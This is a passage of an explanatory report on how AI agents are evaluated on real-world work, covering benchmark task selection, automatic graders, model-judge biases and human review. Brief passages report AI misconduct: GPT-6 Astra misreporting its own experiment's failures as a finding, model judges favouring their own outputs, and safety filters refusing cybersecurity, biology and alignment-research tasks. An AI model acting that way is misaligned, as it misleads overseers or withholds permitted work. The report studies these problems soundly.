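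Conflicting records are harder to grade. If the hotel's receipt shows 412.60 and the card statement shows 421.60, the grader needs a rule for which one prevails. AutomationBench, another benchmark that *ShellBench* describes, has 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications, with misleading records and business rules that the agent has to apply. Because the test supplies the rules, a program can check the final state. In many offices, though, nobody has written the rule down, and two accountants might settle the conflict differently. A test that supplies the rule doesn't measure how an agent would handle the conflict without one.

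Work also spreads across several systems. In one task from Li and colleagues, the agent has to update an on-call rota by reading the schedule in a document, checking the calendar for holidays, searching Slack for swaps that staff have discussed, and posting the new rota. Li and colleagues tried 33 set-ups, and no model solved the task in any of them. To repeat such a test, the evaluator has to return every system to its starting state, which is possible with simulated services but not with live ones. If a live shop redesigns its checkout between two runs, a change in the result may come from the redesign or the agent.

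Longer jobs cost more to run, which limits how often evaluators can repeat them. Running Claude Opus 4.7 on all 281 tasks rebuilt from employees' sessions cost $46.54, or about 17 cents per task. Sun and colleagues put the average cost of one run in their benchmark at $3 to $10 for a leading agent. At that rate, ten attempts at each of 152 tasks would cost roughly $4,600 to $15,200 for a single agent. They repeated runs for only some of the agents, three times each. Li and colleagues used short tasks and simulated services, so they could afford five attempts at every task in every set-up, for a total of more than 7,000 runs.

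The need for a checkable result also affects which jobs get into a benchmark. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is nothing definite to check. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. Clients also pay for original designs, but a benchmark with this rule can't measure how well agents produce them. OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have human experts grade deliverables, so they can include more of this work, but every run is more expensive to assess.

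An evaluator with a limited budget could run a simulated version of the receipts job many times to see how much the results vary. She could then give the agent a few real folders, but no access to the live ledger, to see whether it meets problems that the simulation lacked.

### Which work should a benchmark sample?

An overall score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. An agent that completes 80% of bookkeeping tasks and 10% of chip-design tasks would score 45% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, and 73% on one with nine bookkeeping tasks for every chip-design task.

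Sun and colleagues chose their mix from a list of occupations because they think AI progress follows the tests researchers adopt, and existing tests ignore much of the economy. They found that 13 of their 55 fields had no tasks in any of 16 earlier benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) reaches a similar view and recommends either broad coverage or a focus on neglected fields where the work is already digital, such as management and law. It also calls for more tasks that involve dealing with other people.

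The research firm SemiAnalysis considers it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or by occupation, because it expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors where the most advanced models earn a high return (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). The firm introduced its own benchmark, GDPx, in November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

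*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes how 14 specialist data companies helped make the 206 tasks in GDPx. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Hard tasks are useful for comparing models, because a test that every leading model passes can't show which is best. But the builders set out to write tasks that the best models would rarely solve, so the scores don't estimate how much ordinary work an agent can do in the fields tested, and the zeros in finance and law don't mean that agents are useless to accountants and lawyers.

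Safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment research, and GDPx counts these refusals as failures. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that leaves out the three fields, and say that either ranking can be defended. The ranking that counts refusals is more useful to a security firm that needs the work done, while the one that leaves out the three fields is better for comparing the models' underlying ability.

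SemiAnalysis's case for GDPx rests on a revenue forecast. If the forecast is right, GDPx is a good choice for investors and AI companies that want to follow the most advanced models, but an insurer would still learn nothing from it about handling claims. Agents' Last Exam is more relevant to the insurer because it covers more fields, but a broad benchmark can have very few tasks in any one field. Of the 122 tasks in its current version, 19 are in business and finance and only two are legal. Sun and colleagues also did not match the number of tasks to each field's share of the economy, so the overall score is not an average for the economy.

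An employer can avoid much of this dispute by using her own mix. Lv and colleagues define a weighted score that multiplies the success rate in each category of task by that category's share of real requests, and adds up the results:

S = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is a category's share of requests and s is the agent's success rate in it. If 70% of the office manager's jobs are expense reports and 30% are travel bookings, and an agent completes 90% of the expense reports and 50% of the bookings, she can expect it to complete 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% of her jobs. The estimate holds only if the test tasks in each category are about as difficult as her own, which she can check by adding a few of her own folders to the test.

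## How is it decided whether the job was done?

To calculate the weighted score, evaluators need a success rate for each kind of task, so they first have to decide which runs succeeded. A large benchmark may have tens of thousands of runs, and evaluators leave most of these decisions to automatic graders. Each kind of grader misses certain errors, and the rule for turning a grader's findings into a pass or a fail can change a score by tens of percentage points.

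### Kinds of automatic grader

One way to grade the office manager's receipts is a **state check** like τ-bench's, in which a program compares the final spreadsheet with a correct copy. The program ignores what the agent said about its work, so the agent can't pass by falsely reporting success. If the program compares the whole spreadsheet, not just the cells that needed correcting, it also catches changes nobody requested. It misses anything outside the files it compares, such as an email the agent sent to the hotel. It can also reject good work, for example if the agent flags a missing receipt with a comment and the correct copy uses a coloured cell instead.

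An evaluator can allow for such differences by writing **tests**, small programs that each check one property of the result. One test might check that every amount matches its receipt, and another that the total adds up, regardless of where the agent put its flags. SWE-bench grades software fixes this way. Any solution with the right properties passes, but the tests cover only the properties somebody thought of. An agent could pass both tests even if it had deleted the column with the travellers' notes.

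Some jobs end in a short answer, such as the total that the company owes a traveller. A program can compare the agent's answer with a **reference answer**, as in GAIA. This takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but the reference answer must be correct. An agent can also reach the right total through two errors that cancel out, and many requests have no single right answer. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding a bag under $75 for a full day of backpacking. Many bags would do, and a bag that qualifies today may cost $80 next week.

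For letters, plans and reports, evaluators usually write a rubric and have a model judge decide whether the deliverable meets each criterion. A judge can recognise that the agent told the manager about every missing receipt, whatever words it used. It can also misread the deliverable, be influenced by its style, or reach a different verdict when it grades the same work again.

A program or a model judge can also read the trajectory. Smyth and colleagues used a program to find the files that agents had never opened, which could not have been found by any check of the final report. Reading trajectories can expose a lucky guess, but trajectories are often long, and a grader that requires particular steps may fail an agent that found a sound shortcut.

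### How strictness changes the score

Suppose the rubric for the receipts has eight criteria and an agent meets each of them 95% of the time. Its average score, the share of criteria it meets, is 95%. If a run passes only when it meets all eight, and the failures are independent, the pass rate is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

The same work scores 95% under one rule and 66% under the other. To pass 95% of runs under the stricter rule, the agent would have to meet each criterion about 99.4% of the time.

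If a run must meet all eight criteria to pass, an agent that meets 95% of criteria on average can have any pass rate from 60% to 95%. The rate depends on how failures are distributed across runs, and in practice they are rarely independent. If the agent crashes in 5% of runs, failing all eight criteria each time, and meets every criterion in the rest, 95% of runs pass. If no run fails more than one criterion, the failures are spread over 40% of runs and only 60% pass.

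A run with a slightly incomplete closing message gets the same result as one that deleted the travellers' notes, whether the evaluator averages the criteria or requires all of them. Both runs meet seven of the eight criteria, so both score 87.5% under averaging and fail under the all-or-nothing rule. An evaluator who cares about the difference can make a few criteria mandatory and average the rest.

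### ShellBench

*ShellBench*, published in November 2026, uses the all-or-nothing rule. Its 100 everyday tasks come from more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. The researchers grouped similar requests, and developers built a task for each common situation they chose. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, some of them outdated or misleading. Twelve models attempted each task in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each level. One model did not run in one harness, so there were 53,100 runs instead of 54,000.

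Ten of the tasks have their own test programs. The other 90 have 721 rubric criteria in total, about eight per task. Of these, 340 concern correctness and 381 concern safety. One safety criterion, for example, is that the agent does not recommend that the user pay an invoice twice. The judge is GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the models tested. It opens the files the agent created or changed and decides one criterion at a time, without seeing a reference answer.

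GPT-6 Astra scored highest, passing 62.5% of runs on average across the harnesses. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%, and the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, 18.8%. The average pass rate differed little between harnesses, ranging from 42.9% to 45.2%, but some models varied more. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, passed 64.7% of runs in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code.

In 15.7% of all runs, the agent failed at least one safety criterion. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (about one in ten) failed on safety. In a task about freight charges, the agent recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 runs.

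Still, the 15.7% includes failures that don't indicate harm. One criterion, which 422 of 531 runs failed, requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup also fails. A run that leaves no files fails every safety criterion, even though it probably endangered no one. Excluding such runs lowers Gemini 4 Carbon's failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%. The judge's safety verdicts also need more checking, since human annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in a sample.

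### The right restaurant and a failing grade

In one *ShellBench* task, a user called Zainab needs a restaurant for four people after work. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. The agent has 180 files to search. An old web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open that evening, but an email says it is closed for a private party. A Thai restaurant has a free table, but at the wrong branch. Kesar Kitchen, where Zainab already has a confirmed booking, meets all the requirements.

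Of 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only the criterion that requires the agent's note to name the files behind its decision, and they received the same grade as a run that recommended a closed bistro.

The criterion is reasonable because Zainab asked for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call", so a note without them leaves part of the job undone. Naming the files also lets her check the choice in a minute or two. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, defends the strict rule by arguing that one missing requirement can decide whether work is ready to use.

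The condition for passing is more specific than the request. The note has to name five sources: the group chat, the travel time in Zainab's calendar, a record of past restaurant bills, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. One run with Claude Opus 5.5 failed because its note left out two of them. Zainab never said how many sources she expected, and a careful human assistant might have named only the booking and the past bills. Requiring sources is reasonable, but failing a note that names three of the five is too strict. The pass rate of 29% is also a poor estimate of how often Zainab would end up at a suitable restaurant.

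Similar criteria appear in 77 of the 100 tasks. Rescoring the runs without them raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Also dropping the criteria about outdated information raised it to 74.7%, but that change is harder to justify, because a plan based on an old timetable is wrong. Weaker models gained more. With both kinds of criteria removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 35.4% to 58.3%, which narrowed its gap to GPT-6 Astra from 27 points to 16.

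According to *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), omissions accounted for 51% of failures on the benchmark, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information it left out. An employer might prevent some of these failures by telling the agent to compare its answer with the request before finishing.

The choice of criteria also affects how the harnesses rank, and the benchmark's makers have an interest in that ranking. The OpenClaw Foundation, where Koc is chief architect, makes the OpenClaw harness, and several of the researchers maintain it. OpenClaw ranked first of the five harnesses, but without the criteria on sources and outdated information, it falls to fourth and Codex, OpenAI's harness, rises from fourth to first. In the dinner task with GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine Codex runs failed only because they didn't name sources, compared with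 one of nine OpenClaw runs.

This doesn't show that anyone wrote the criteria to favour OpenClaw. OpenClaw's standard instructions may just make models more likely to cite their files, which some users would value. The researchers also published the rescored results themselves, and OpenClaw's original lead over Codex was only 0.2 points. Neither ranking gives an employer a good reason to choose one of these harnesses over the other.

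### EverydayBench

Huang and colleagues designed their benchmark, also from November 2026, for work with many acceptable results. It has 77 tasks on the live web, in areas such as shopping, travel, research and business. At least three people agreed on the success criteria for each task in advance, but they did not set a single correct answer. In one task, the agent must recommend one to three studios to rent, and it may choose any that meet the criteria.

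The benchmark checks this work in three ways. First, a program recomputes whatever it can from the agent's submission alone, such as the cost of moving into each studio. Second, a model judge reads the web pages the agent cited and checks whether they support its claims about rent and availability. Third, the judge takes the results of the first two checks into account and scores each part of the deliverable from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how clearly the recommendation explains the trade-offs, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5.

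To pass, a run needs a weighted average score of at least 85% of the maximum and no part scored below 3. Suppose a deliverable has four parts of equal weight. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 add up to 17 out of 20, or 85%, so the run passes. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 also add up to 17, but the run fails because the part that scored 2 is seriously deficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks, or 54.55%. The researchers also calculated how many tasks would pass if the minimum average were different. The last column covers all 19 combinations of model and harness on the main leaderboard.

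| Minimum average | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | All 19 combinations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| 80% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 67.5% | 44.1% |
| 85% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| 90% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 18.4% |
| 95% | 11.7% | 15.6% | 10.4% | 7.4% |

Lowering the minimum for passing from 85% to 75% would let Claude Opus 5.5 pass 24 more tasks, which means many of its failures were close to passing. The ranking of the agents stays much the same for any minimum between 75% and 90%. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing agents than for measuring how often an agent's work is good enough, because that depends on what the employer will accept.

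Some criteria cover needs that the user did not state. In one task, a user who plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to visitors asks for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol lost marks because it didn't check whether local rules allow such rentals. A good adviser would have checked, but criteria like this make the score depend partly on the curators' opinion of what a user needs.

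A false claim does not automatically fail a run, because a problem such as an unreachable web page may matter little to the deliverable as a whole. However, this means an agent can pass with an unsupported claim in its report.

The date of grading also affects the score. When the judge graded the same submissions again after 30 days, their average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4%, because prices, availability and other details on the cited pages had changed. When three agents did the tasks again a month later, their scores did not systematically decline. Evaluators who use live websites therefore need to grade each run promptly.

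### How far to trust a model judge

Huang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4, with two human annotators, who scored 72 parts of deliverables using the same descriptions and findings as the judge. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It averaged 0.628 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.642 between the two annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, though their own agreement was far from perfect. The gap was somewhat larger for whether web pages supported the agents' claims, with 0.709 between the judge and people and 0.810 between people.

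The researchers also planted 472 faults, for instance by changing a price or citing the wrong page. The judge caught 90.7% of them, but it missed 17 of 120 altered values and wrongly flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims. A simpler judge, which gave one overall score without a rubric or separate checks, caught 80.7%, and its scores for the same work varied about three times as much between gradings.

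For *ShellBench*, annotators checked 290 individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts and reached a clear answer on 278. The judge agreed with them on 89.9% of these. Its passes were more trustworthy than its fails, since the annotators confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails.

The all-or-nothing rule magnifies such errors. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria an agent has met, a flawless run with eight criteria has about a 15% chance of failing, because 0.98⁸ is about 0.85. When 40 unchanged submissions were graded repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Some of an agent's apparent inconsistency across runs may therefore come from the judge.

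Judges also have systematic biases. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance lists a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of options, and too much weight on grammar and formatting. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, measured several of these biases in five older models. Style had by far the largest effect, and most of the judges preferred formatted text to plain prose. The order of the answers hardly mattered. Three judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, so an evaluator can't apply one standard correction for length to every judge.

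A model judge may also favour its own work. In September 2026, Arena reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If people chose a model's answer in 30 of 100 comparisons, the model would choose it in 51. The comparison with people is useful because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the preference was deserved. But when stronger models were wrong, they were more inclined to favour their own wrong answers.

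Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgement on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge wrongly votes for its own answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer. Only 51% of the initial self-preference findings remained statistically significant after this correction. The bias is probably real, but some studies have overstated it. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges can also favor models from their own family.

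In *ShellBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own runs and those of two other OpenAI models. The top three models finished within 1.1 points of one another, so even a slight bias could have decided their order. A large effect is less likely, because asking whether a note names a certain file leaves less room for the judge's taste than asking it to choose between two answers. EverydayBench also used an OpenAI model as the judge, but two Claude models came first. They might have led by more with a different judge. An evaluator can check for bias by having a model from another company regrade a sample and asking human experts to review the cases where the two judges disagree.

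Some judging errors happen because the judge only reads the work. In November 2026, Arena described having an agent judge a finished application by using it, and reported that this improved the evaluation. The agent can find a button that does nothing, which may not be obvious from the code or a screenshot.

### A right result from a wrong process

Suppose one of the office manager's receipts is too faded to read, and the agent guesses that the amount is 84.00. If the guess happens to be right, the spreadsheet matches the correct copy and the run passes, even though an agent that guesses at unreadable receipts will eventually enter a wrong amount.

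Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, tried to measure how often agents succeed in spite of such faults. Their dataset does not come from the OpenClaw Foundation, but the agents in it used the OpenClaw harness. Six open-weight models worked on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how well models use tools. The researchers then had a language model look for five kinds of fault in the trajectories:

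- carrying on without justification after signs that the task was beyond the agent's abilities
- making a change before resolving an important ambiguity
- committing firmly to a conclusion on weak evidence
- writing to an outside system before checking enough
- ignoring an error and moving on to riskier actions

Of the 31,135 runs that passed the outcome check, 2,904 (9.33%) had at least one of these faults. Two people independently labelled a sample of 300 runs, and their final labels marked 25 (8.3%) as faulty, which is close to the model's figure.

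The 9.33% may not all have been right results. Only 129 of the dataset's 31,264 runs failed the outcome check, which is remarkably few for models of this size and age. The tasks may have been easy, but the check may also have been lenient. If it was, a stricter check would have caught some of the faulty runs without anyone reading trajectories. The share could also be quite different for current agents doing longer jobs.

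Detecting these faults automatically is difficult. Liu and colleagues report that the language model's labels matched the human ones in 93.3% of the 300 sampled runs, but a grader that called every run normal would have matched 91.7%. The labels also matched in 128 of 140 cases from a second sample, which is better evidence because it contained more faults. In a larger test set, GPT-5.4 without special training caught 81% of the runs labelled faulty. But it flagged 41.6% of all runs when only 14.8% were labelled faulty, so about seven in ten of its flags were wrong according to the labels. A small model trained on the labelled examples caught the same share of faulty runs while flagging only 18.2% of all runs.

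Clearer instructions also helped. With a written guide to the five faults, GPT-5.4's F1 score on the human-labelled sample rose from 0.286 to 0.557. F1 penalises both missed faults and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The model is still too unreliable to fail a run without further review. For the receipts, the manager may find a narrower check more useful, such as a program that lists every receipt the agent never opened and every amount it entered after failing to read the file.

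## What do human reviewers add, and how is their review organised?

A person can notice a fault that nobody thought to put in a test or a rubric. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried grading freelance projects with a detailed rubric for each. A deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, so they had people judge each deliverable as a whole instead.

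Reviewers still need a standard to judge the work against. The office manager could ask whether the agent's spreadsheet is better than her bookkeeper's, whether she would pay a freelancer for it, whether it is as good as her firm's usual work, or whether she can copy it into the ledger without changes. The same spreadsheet might meet one of these standards and fail another. Researchers have tried all four on real work.

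### Better than a professional's work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had experts compare AI deliverables with those of human professionals. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The researchers published 220 of them and used these for the main results. Each takes a professional an average of 404 minutes, or almost seven hours.

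A grader from the same occupation receives the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt against the professional's work. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%. Both models are now more than a year old.

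This is pairwise comparison, as on Arena, but it avoids two of the faults of chatbot voting. Graders compare each AI deliverable with a professional's, so uniformly bad agents would all lose, whereas some would have to win if they were compared only with each other. The graders also know the occupation, have the source files and spend over an hour on each comparison.

Appearance still influences reviewers' verdicts. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for layout faults, before submitting it raised its win rate by five percentage points. Some of that gain is deserved, because over half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares, which few clients would accept. Like an Arena rating, the win rate also doesn't distinguish a steady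 agent from an erratic one.

A loss doesn't show how bad the work was, either, so Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% in the catastrophic group, which included insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. Most of the other ratings were for work that was usable but weaker.

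GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, then at most about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit (0.61 × 0.29). An employer who needs usable work would therefore rate GPT-5 much higher than its win rate suggests, but one who can't tolerate a catastrophic error might still reject it, since up to one deliverable in fifty could contain such an error.

These estimates apply to requests that spell out the job. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

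### Acceptable to a paying client

Mazeika and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, built the Remote Labor Index mainly from freelancers' past work. It has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video, audio production and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours, which raises the average to 28.9 hours. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private.

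Evaluators read the brief, study the professional's deliverable and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The agent's version must also satisfy the brief as well as the professional's does. If the professional left out something minor, evaluators excuse the agent for the same omission. If they find a flaw that makes the deliverable unusable, they stop early and fail the project. The majority verdict of three evaluators decides whether a project passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

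The first results, in October 2025, were very low:

| Agent | Automation rate | Value of completed projects, out of $143,991 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, so its successes were mostly on cheaper jobs. Agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

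In a review of about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete work in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one fault. The failures were often obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one 3D view to the next.

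GPT-5 won 39.0% of comparisons in GDPval but completed only 1.7% of these projects. The projects themselves are a more likely cause than a stricter standard, which can't explain much of the difference because both studies compare the agent's work with a professional's. The projects took people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, and many require video, audio or 3D models. The researchers also excluded categories such as content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so the automation rate is too low an estimate for freelance work in general.

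Scores have since risen sharply from the earlier best of 4.17%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, the figure first reported. The newer models ran in a stronger harness, so part of the rise may come from the harness. All three models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

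The index excludes work that requires talking to the client or joining a team, so even a perfect score would leave much of a freelancer's job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) review the index and GDPval in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

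### Good enough for the reviewer's own team

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The staff judge the results by the standard they apply to one another's work. A model's score is the share of rubric items its work meets, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

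Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported the October results for six models on five categories of task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Every task was still a failure by Epoch's standard, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The rubric items a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

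In one particularly serious failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the report might have believed it. Fable 5.1's weakness in graphic design was easier to spot. The model had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one.

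In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An employer choosing between them on the index alone would have missed this difference.

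Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so even within one organisation the verdict can depend on whose work the reviewer compares the model's with. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Epoch's average doesn't measure how much of Epoch's work AI already does, because Hong and colleagues may remove a task from the test once models master it. They dropped a basic charting task in October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The results also come from one small research organisation, but other employers can copy the method. The office manager could write down what she checks in her bookkeeper's expense reports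 and use the same list to check the agent's.

### Fit to merge

Open-source software projects already have maintainers who decide whether work is good enough. When a programmer submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for changes. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written the code.

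The main analysis used pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Maintainers either accepted each one or requested changes and gave their main reason for rejecting it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and accepted only 68% of them, although earlier maintainers had merged all 47 into the projects.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge a model's code for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI pull requests that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores.

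Reviewers rejected some code for its style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected other code because it broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, even though it had passed every test. A user who only wants the bug fixed might accept code with style or convention problems, but the maintainer has to work with that code for years.

Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may be quite different for current models.

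An earlier METR study, in 2025, tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 harder tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later sample. METR's own staff reviewed the agent's code, and none of the four test-passing pull requests they reviewed was ready to merge. This is weak evidence about the share of test-passing code that is ready to merge, because even if half of it were, four rejections in a row would happen one time in sixteen.

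### Disagreement between reviewers

Graders in GDPval had an agreement score of 71%. GDPval counted two identical verdicts as full agreement, a preference and a tie as half agreement, and opposite preferences as none. Two graders who tossed coins to choose a preference would score 50% on this measure, so 71% is only 21 points above chance.

Suppose each comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each grader finds the right answer with probability p. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

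p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives a p of about 0.82. If graders make mistakes equally in both directions, a model that should win 30% of comparisons will appear to win 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18, or about 37%. This error pulls every win rate towards 50%, which makes a weak model look better than it is, and averaging over more graders doesn't remove it. Taking the majority of three verdicts on each comparison would reduce it, since the majority would be right about 92% of the time. In practice, some of the disagreement is about taste and has no right answer.

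Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed on acceptance 94.4% of the time. They had watched training videos, and the researchers revised the instructions until agreement was high enough. But the agreement rate is weak evidence of their skill, because almost all the deliverables failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree 95% of the time. At an acceptance rate of 15.8%, random agreement would fall to 73%, so a high agreement rate would now be stronger evidence. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves and its flaws become harder to see.

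The evaluators agreed much less often, 56.9% of the time, when they compared two agents' deliverables and could choose either one or a tie. Random choices would agree 33% of the time. As in BrowserArena, most disagreements were over whether to call a tie. Evaluators preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases.

METR used the human solutions to measure how inconsistent the maintainers' reviews were, which is a good idea because it shows how often they reject acceptable code. The maintainers rated about 85% of these solutions as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections seem to have been over details. When METR counted any code that reached this 80% mark as a pass, the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgements stayed about the same.

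The 68% is based on only 47 human solutions, however, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%, and METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good code from an AI as good code from a person.

### Guessing which work is a machine's

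Reviewers who know that a machine did the work may look harder for faults, or excuse faults they would not accept from a colleague. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged, so graders could still guess the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

METR's maintainers knew that people had written some of the code, but not which code. They could have recognised the human solutions, since these were already in their projects, and METR acknowledges that AI-written code has distinctive patterns.

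In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's because they use it as the reference. Their training covers common faults in AI work, such as unreadable text in images. This helps them find real errors quickly but may make them suspicious of acceptable work. The October summary of Epoch's tests doesn't mention blinding.

An evaluator could reduce the problem by mixing some human work with the agent's without telling the reviewers, as METR did. If reviewers also reject a third of the human work, the agent's failure rate needs a similar correction.

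### Missed errors

The evaluators of freelance projects had about 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average. That is long enough to notice that a video is eight seconds long, but probably not to check every measurement in a set of architectural drawings. Missed faults would make the agents look better than they are, so the researchers rechecked every deliverable the evaluators had accepted. This was easy when the best agent had about six successes, but it takes longer now that Fable 5 has about 38.

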